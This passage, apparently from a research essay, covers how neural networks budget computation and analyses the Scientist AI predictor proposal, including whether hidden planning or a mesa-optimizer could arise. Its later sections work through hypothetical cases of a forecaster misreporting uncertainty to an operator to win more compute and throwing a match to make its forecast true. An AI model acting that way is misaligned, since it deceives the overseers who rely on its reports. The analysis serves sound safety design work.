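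When an imagined path reached the goal, the network became more likely to take that path's first move and less likely to imagine another path. When the path failed, the network became less likely to take that move. In effect, it used the researchers' tool for imagining paths to try candidates until one worked. The network outputs the probability of imagining a path alongside the probabilities of the four moves, so it again decides when to think using a budgeting rule.

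Jensen and colleagues also compared the network with 94 people who played the same game. People thought longer in situations where the network was more likely to imagine a path, but the correlation was weak (0.19). The distance to the goal predicted their thinking time better (0.27), and the correlation with the network fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance. Much of the pattern that people and the network share could therefore come from a one-cue rule of thinking longer when the goal is further away.

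The amount of thinking also depended on what the network could already do. Smaller networks often imagined more paths than larger ones, and networks of every size imagined fewer as training went on. When the range of mazes is fixed, networks gradually learn to react directly instead of planning, much as Paglieri and colleagues suggested for their language-model agent.

### When a limit on description length favours simple rules

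According to the compression argument, pressure for short descriptions will favour search when tasks are varied enough. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, found conditions in which this pressure produces simple heuristics. Their model learns from practice how to choose between two options that differ in several attributes. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes the model as a recurrent network with a limit on the number of bits needed to write down its decision method.

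Suppose you are choosing between two films. One has a better average rating, while the other has a well-known director and an Oscar. You could decide by the rating alone, because it is the best guide to what you enjoy, and pick the first film. Psychologists call this heuristic one-reason decision-making. You could instead count the points in favour of each film and pick the second, a heuristic they call equal weighting.

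Which method the model learned depended on what it knew about its environment:

| What the model knows in advance | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most, but not by how much | Decide by the most important attribute |
| That every attribute counts in an option's favour | Give all attributes equal weight |
| Neither | Learn a separate weight for each attribute |

Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in three experiments with people. The vast majority used a heuristic when it was the best strategy for someone with limited computational resources.

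A limit on description length therefore favours whatever short method works, which is sometimes a rule with a single cue. The same could happen with budgeting computation, where confidence alone is often a good guide. The experiments do not test this directly, because they concern which option to choose, not how long to think. But Binz and colleagues mention more closely related earlier work by Lieder and colleagues, who used rational metareasoning to derive a one-reason heuristic for people with limited time.

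### Changing the price while the problem stays the same

All the networks that controlled how much computation they did used more of it when it was likely to help. They could have been relying on an estimate of the value of computation or on a cue such as confidence or distance, because the two usually change together. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the penalty for computation or the reward for success while keeping the problem the same.

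Suppose one more step of thinking would raise the chance of solving a level by 2 percentage points. If a solution is worth 10, the expected gain is 0.2, so the network should think when the penalty for a step is 0.1 and act when it is 0.3. If a solution is worth 30, the expected gain is 0.6, so the network should think with either penalty. A network that waits until its plan has settled would behave the same way in all four cases.

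None of the experiments above made this change to a single trained network. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues forced their networks to think, which measures the benefit of thinking but doesn't let the network choose whether to think. In Jensen and colleagues' main experiments, each round of thinking took 120 milliseconds. In another version, each imagined move took 24 milliseconds, so the time still followed a fixed formula. Hamrick and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues varied the penalty for thinking but trained a separate network for each penalty, so training could have adjusted a simple rule to suit each one.

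To test fairly whether a network separately estimates the gain from more computation, the network must have access to the penalty for computation and must have been trained with different penalties. Budd and colleagues' planner meets both conditions, and it did respond to the penalty. But that response is not enough to show that it estimates the gain separately, because a network can also learn a different confidence threshold for each penalty. Testing penalties outside the training range would be more revealing, as would multiplying the penalty and all the rewards by the same number, which should leave the best amount of computation unchanged.

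Probes could test whether a network estimates the gain from one more step of computation separately from the penalty for taking that step. If it does, a probe for the gain should give the same reading when only the penalty changes. Raising the estimate inside the network should also make it compute for longer, and the effect should be larger when the penalty is close to the level at which the network would otherwise stop.

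The same method could apply to language models. Re-FORC and *Scout Before You Route* show that a model's activations contain useful information about its chance of success. But the model's decision to stop thinking may depend on something else, just as the Sokoban network's activations predicted the player's path but had little effect on it. An experimenter could train a model with a stated penalty per token, give it the same problem at several penalties, and find the activations that predict the gain from more reasoning. If changing those activations changed when the model stops, and the effect varied with the penalty as it should, that would be good evidence that the model estimates the value of computation.

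## Predictors that must manage their own computation

Some researchers want to build AI systems that only predict and explain, hoping that such systems could be highly capable without pursuing goals, and so without the risk of pursuing the wrong ones. But accurate prediction takes computation, and a predictor with a limited amount has to use it selectively. If training makes the predictor good at this, it may contain a process that chooses among actions to raise a score, which closely resembles the goal pursuit its designers wanted to avoid.

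### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for such a system, called Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. A neural network called the inference machine then estimates the probability of any answer to any question, averaged over the theories.

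Calculating these averages exactly is intractable. We can easily estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but to work back from wet grass to the chance of rain, we have to consider every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler. The network therefore learns during training to approximate the answer quickly. For harder questions, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a variable-length stage in which the system generates explanations or proofs before it answers.

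A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes this stage more precisely. A component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to the question, and the network that estimates probabilities, now named the Predictor, evaluates how likely they are to be true. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. Choosing which statements to consider and how many sets to sample is metareasoning.

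*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, argues that only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral. The component that proposes ideas can even produce self-serving arguments, because the neutral one will evaluate them. Designers could then let the less trusted component manage computation.

However, even if the Predictor evaluates the Explainer's proposals neutrally, its estimates can still be wrong because of what the Explainer leaves out. Suppose a system gives medical advice only if it puts the chance of harm below 0.05, and the Predictor's quick estimate for a pair of drugs is 0.01. If the Explainer raises the possibility that the drugs interact, the Predictor gives this a 0.1 chance of being true, with a 0.6 chance of harm if it is true and 0.01 if it isn't. The estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9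 × 0.01 = 0.069, and the system withholds the advice. If the Explainer never mentions an interaction, the estimate stays at 0.01 and the system gives the advice. Training should narrow such gaps between estimates because it penalizes inconsistent probabilities, but a Predictor with limited computation will still have some.

### Whether planning could arise inside it

Bengio and colleagues accept that agency might emerge in a system like this and say the threat needs more research, but they give several reasons to think it unlikely. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. Each query goes to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier ones. A theory that contains a hidden agenda is longer, and each additional bit halves its prior probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less likely. Finally, the network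 never has enough computation, so using some of it to plan a takeover would make its predictions worse.

This last argument resembles Vendrov's objection that search takes up some of a network's fixed amount of computation. It is a good argument against planning that doesn't improve accuracy. But planning what to compute can save more computation than it uses, so a fixed amount of computation could also favor this kind of planning. The remaining worry is that a network could reuse planning machinery it developed for one purpose for another.

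The 2026 paper addresses the possibility that training produces a mesa-optimizer. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require a Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. They prove that training produces such a Predictor with probability at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

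To illustrate why R should be small, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a planner with a harmful goal would be a common cause of all the errors, and if the errors always occurred together, one Predictor in 100 would make them all.

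The theorem does not assume independence, but it is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, without proving it, and acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training has no direct signal favouring dangerous Predictors. That reason is weaker if the need to save computation leads training to build a planner anyway, because the Predictor might then need fewer further changes to become dangerous.

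### What a computation is worth to a forecaster

The value of a computation depends on how the designer scores the final answer. A common score for probability forecasts is log loss, which is −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be true. Tuisov proves that under log loss, the one-step value of a computation before costs equals the information it gives about the answer:

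one-step gain = H(Z) − E[H(Z | Y)] = I(Z; Y).

Z is the answer and Y is the result of the computation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the expected fall in uncertainty about Z from learning Y. A system minimizes its expected log loss by reporting its actual belief as its forecast, and that minimum loss equals the entropy of the belief. A computation therefore lowers the expected loss by exactly as much as it lowers the expected entropy.

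Suppose a system gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, and a simulation would predict the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Running the simulation would move the probability of rain to either 0.8 or 0.2, and either way the entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The system should run the simulation if this gain of 0.28 bits outweighs the computation required.

A forecaster with this score only has to estimate how far its own uncertainty will fall, without knowing what anyone will do with the forecast. But the theorem covers only the one-step value, so the forecaster can still stop too early. Suppose it rains if and only if exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition independently has an even chance. Checking one condition alone gives no information about rain, so a forecaster that looks only one step ahead may check neither, even though checking both would settle the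 question.

Under other scores, information and value can differ widely. The table uses the same simulation to compare log loss with a score that gives 1 for a correct yes-or-no answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Chance of rain before the simulation | Gain under log loss | Gain for a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 bits | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 bits | 0 |

In the second row, a result pointing to dry weather would lower the chance of rain only to 0.69. The best answer would still be "yes", so the simulation has no value even though it is informative.

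Tuisov shows that choosing computations by how much information they give can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose a system must guess whether two unrelated statements are true. The first has an even chance of being true, and a wrong guess loses 0.01. The second has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and a wrong guess loses 1. Learning whether the first is true gives 1 bit of information and lowers the expected loss by 0.005. Learning whether the second is true gives only 0.47 bits but lowers the expected loss by 0.1, twenty times as much.

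If the loss depends only on the answer and always lies between 0 and 1, a computation that gives I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) can lower the expected loss by at most √(I/2). A computation that gives 0.02 nats, for example, can lower it by at most 0.1. This is only an upper bound, so a computation can give a lot of information and still not lower the expected loss.

This is a problem for a predictor that also serves as a safety check, as Scientist AI is meant to. If the system withholds any answer with a chance of harm above 0.05, a computation that might move the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 would not change the decision. The system would need information about the threshold and the stakes to use computation where it affects decisions. Bengio and colleagues instead want any learned component that chooses tool calls to be judged by whether it improves the Predictor's training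 objective, regardless of effects in the world. If that objective is log loss, the component will choose calls for the information they provide and will sometimes use computation on details that cannot change a decision.

### Computations and actions

Tuisov's results exclude steps that change the outside world, and this exclusion matters in forecasting. For example, in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a footballer asked to predict the result of a World Cup match can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

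Suppose the team has an even chance of losing. A simulation that is right 80 per cent of the time moves the predicted probability of defeat to 0.8 or 0.2, but these average to 0.5, because simulating the match doesn't affect its result. Throwing the match moves the probability close to 1 and lowers the expected log loss by almost one bit, compared with 0.28 bits for the simulation. A system that could do either, and was scored only on the accuracy of its final forecast, would prefer to throw the match.

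Experiments fall between the two, since they give information but also affect the world. Bengio and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more computation could remove from uncertainty that only new data could. In their design, a generator suggests experiments based on how much information they would give about competing theories, but people decide whether to run them. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to intervene to find out which is right.

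### Whether choosing computations is agency

A system that chooses its own computations is arguably an agent. Tuisov formulates the choice as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting in steps. A system that solves this problem well looks ahead, compares actions and takes the one with the best expected score. This fits the classical definition of a rational agent, an entity that acts as though it had beliefs and chose actions to further its preferences.

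The best reply is that the score doesn't favor any outcome in the world over another. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The rain simulation is worth 0.28 bits whether it ends up pointing to rain or dry weather, and swapping the two labels wouldn't change that value. Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea as consequence-invariance, which requires the Predictor to give the same probabilities when future outcomes are swapped in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

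The opposite view is that managing computation is internal to the system and involves no agency. LawZero says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs, in a minimal sense, if those consequences influence its outputs. A predictor that picks its next computation from the results of earlier ones does not meet this definition, because what people do with its answers does not affect which computation it picks.

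But a system gets its computation from outside, and its answers can affect how much it gets. Suppose an operator gives extra computing to a system that reports high uncertainty, and training scores a whole series of forecasts together. A system that believes rain has a probability of 0.8 but reports 0.7 loses about 0.04 bits on that forecast. If the misreport gets it one more simulation, which improves a later forecast by 0.28 bits, misleading the operator improves its total score. The system can learn to do this without any preference about the weather or the operator, as long as more computing improves its score. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

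Their training rules would exclude this example, because training could not reward a forecast for its effect on the operator. Whether the system counts as an "agent" therefore matters less than which outcomes count toward its score. Choosing computations is a form of planning, but it gives a system a reason to influence the world only if its outputs can affect its later computation or the questions it later receives, and training rewards that effect. Long episodes and budgets shared across queries make this possible, and they are also among the conditions that make explicit reasoning about the value of computation useful.

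### Removing the conditions by design

Designers could avoid these conditions. The Scientist AI papers do not measure how much accuracy or computing this would sacrifice, but experiments on other systems give a rough idea.

The simplest option is to use a fixed amount of computation for every query, so the system never has to decide when to stop. In Kassenaar and colleagues' experiment, fixed thinking needed 27 per cent more tokens to match the accuracy of a model that chose its own mode. The waste could be much greater for a system that estimates rare dangers by sampling. If each sample gave a yes or no, 100 samples would estimate a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, but estimating a probability near 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 9,900 samples. Using one number for all queries would therefore mean wasting samples on most of them or accepting poor estimates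 of rare harms. The system could also decline to answer when it is too uncertain, as Bengio and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses, but it would answer fewer questions.

A designer could instead let the amount vary but give each query its own allowance, so that tokens saved on one query cannot be used on another. This may not hurt the performance of current language models, since in the longest exams described earlier they did better with an equal split than with their own division of the budget. But when tokens are scarce, an equal split can do much worse than a good allocator. On Wan and colleagues' mostly easy set, their method answered more than three times as many questions correctly as an equal split did.

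Their method uses an outside scheduler, a separate program that sets the allowance for each question before the model starts. This keeps most decisions about computation out of the network and in rules that people can inspect. It suits Scientist AI, whose designers want any necessary agency to be in explicit code that people can audit. A scheduler may still reason about the value of computation, so this option moves the reasoning out of the network without eliminating it. The scheduler also has to rely on forecasts, because it sets each allowance before the work begins. On the same set, crudely dropping half of the questions did nearly as well as the full method, so a designer might lose little by keeping the program simple.

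None of these options removes competition for computation within a single query. If the Explainer can examine only ten statements, each one it picks takes the place of another. To remove that choice, a designer would have to fix the list in advance or select statements at random, and would lose most of the benefit of having an Explainer.

Short episodes prevent a system from doing computation that helps only with later queries. Scientist AI is the extreme case because it keeps no memory between queries. It has to repeat any work that several queries need, so a 10-unit calculation that helps with 40 queries takes 400 units. Accuracy can also suffer. The Sokoban network without memory between moves solved fewer levels than the recurrent one, although the two also differed in other ways. Outside code could store results and supply them with later queries, which would avoid much of the repeated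 work. But Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into its next query.
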